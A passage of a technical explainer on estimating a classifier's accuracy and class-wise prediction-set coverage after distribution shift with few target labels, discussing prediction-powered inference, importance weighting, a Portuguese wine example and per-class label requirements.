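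For accuracy, the method can use the classifier's confidence. If average confidence is higher on the 300 labeled inputs than on all the target inputs, the labeled ones were probably easier than usual, and the estimate moves down:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} = \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{labeled}} + \omega\,\big(\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{all}} - \overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{labeled}}\big).$$

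Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, derive the best weight $\omega$ for estimators of this form. With $n$ labeled and $N$ unlabeled inputs, using this weight multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2/(1 + n/N)$ in large samples, where $\rho$ is the correlation between confidence and being right. A correlation of 0.5 makes 300 labels worth about 400, and a correlation of 0.8 makes them worth about 820. With no correlation, the variance is the same as with the labels alone. Badly calibrated confidence makes the estimates that use no labels inaccurate, but here it only reduces precision.

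In this formula, the classifier's predicted labels cannot replace its confidence. Zou and colleagues point out that a model's own predictions are useless for estimating its mean squared error, because comparing them with themselves always gives an error of zero. For the same reason, a classifier's accuracy measured against its own predicted labels is always 1, so the correction is zero.

The formula assumes that the labeled inputs are a random sample of the target. *Covariance-Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) meets this assumption in its tests on real data. The predictor's training data is distributed differently from the data under study, but the labeled points are a random subset of the data under study, so no assumption about the shift is needed.

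Zou and colleagues also extend the method to cases where labeled and unlabeled inputs have different distributions. One version reweights labeled source examples, so it requires covariate shift and enough source examples of every kind of target input. The forest plots above 3,000 meters don't meet the second condition. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without new labels commonly assume that each input's label probabilities stay the same. It studies cases where the population changes and data faults appear at the same time.

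If the auditor decides which target inputs to label, these conditions are easier to meet. The auditor can label inputs that look unfamiliar more often than others, as long as every input has a known chance of selection, and weight each labeled input by one divided by that chance. Zou and colleagues tested this kind of design on data about Portuguese wines. They labeled wines with a high quality score with probability 0.3 and the rest with probability 0.2, then measured how well density distinguishes red wine from white:

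| Measure | Standard error, labeled wines only | With predictions | With every wine labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wines above the density cutoff | 0.0260 | 0.0124 | 0.0121 |
| White wines above the density cutoff | 0.0111 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| AUROC | 0.0153 | 0.0082 | 0.0069 |

Halving the standard error is equivalent to having about four times as many labels. But the predictions came from a model with an AUROC of 0.996 on these wines, and few classifiers predict that well after a serious shift.

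### Labels for every class

Three hundred labels can be enough to measure overall accuracy but still miss a class on which the classifier always fails. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels are needed for prediction sets to contain the true label at least 90% of the time for every class. A prediction set lists every class whose score passes a threshold, so it can include several plausible labels instead of one.

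Prediction sets can contain the true label at a high rate overall but rarely do so for some classes. When a classifier for everyday objects was moved from clip art to photos, its prediction sets contained the true label 98.1% of the time overall, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class from source labels raised the lowest class rate to 86.4%. When an action-recognition model was moved to a different sensor, the same method raised the lowest class rate only from 0% to 0.1%.

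Han and colleagues prove that if the shift is unrestricted, source labels and unlimited unlabeled target inputs are not enough to determine the right thresholds. Without target labels, a prediction set can still be valid, since a set that lists every label always contains the true one, but it may be useless, like the accuracy bound of 1 when $q$ is unknown.

With target labels, their method sets each threshold at a high score among the labeled examples of that class. The highest of $m$ scores can still fall below the required threshold, with probability up to $0.9^m$. To keep the total failure probability within 5% for 60 classes, they require $0.9^m \le 0.05/120$, so each class needs at least 74 labels, or 4,440 in all. With fewer labels, some sets include a class automatically. For $K$ classes and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ in the thresholds, the number of labels must grow in proportion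 to $K\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$, and no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can do better in general.

Rare classes increase the number of labels needed when labels come from a random sample of the target. With 345 classes, the method needs 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. In a simulation where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, a random sample of that size left 59% of the classes without a usable threshold on average.
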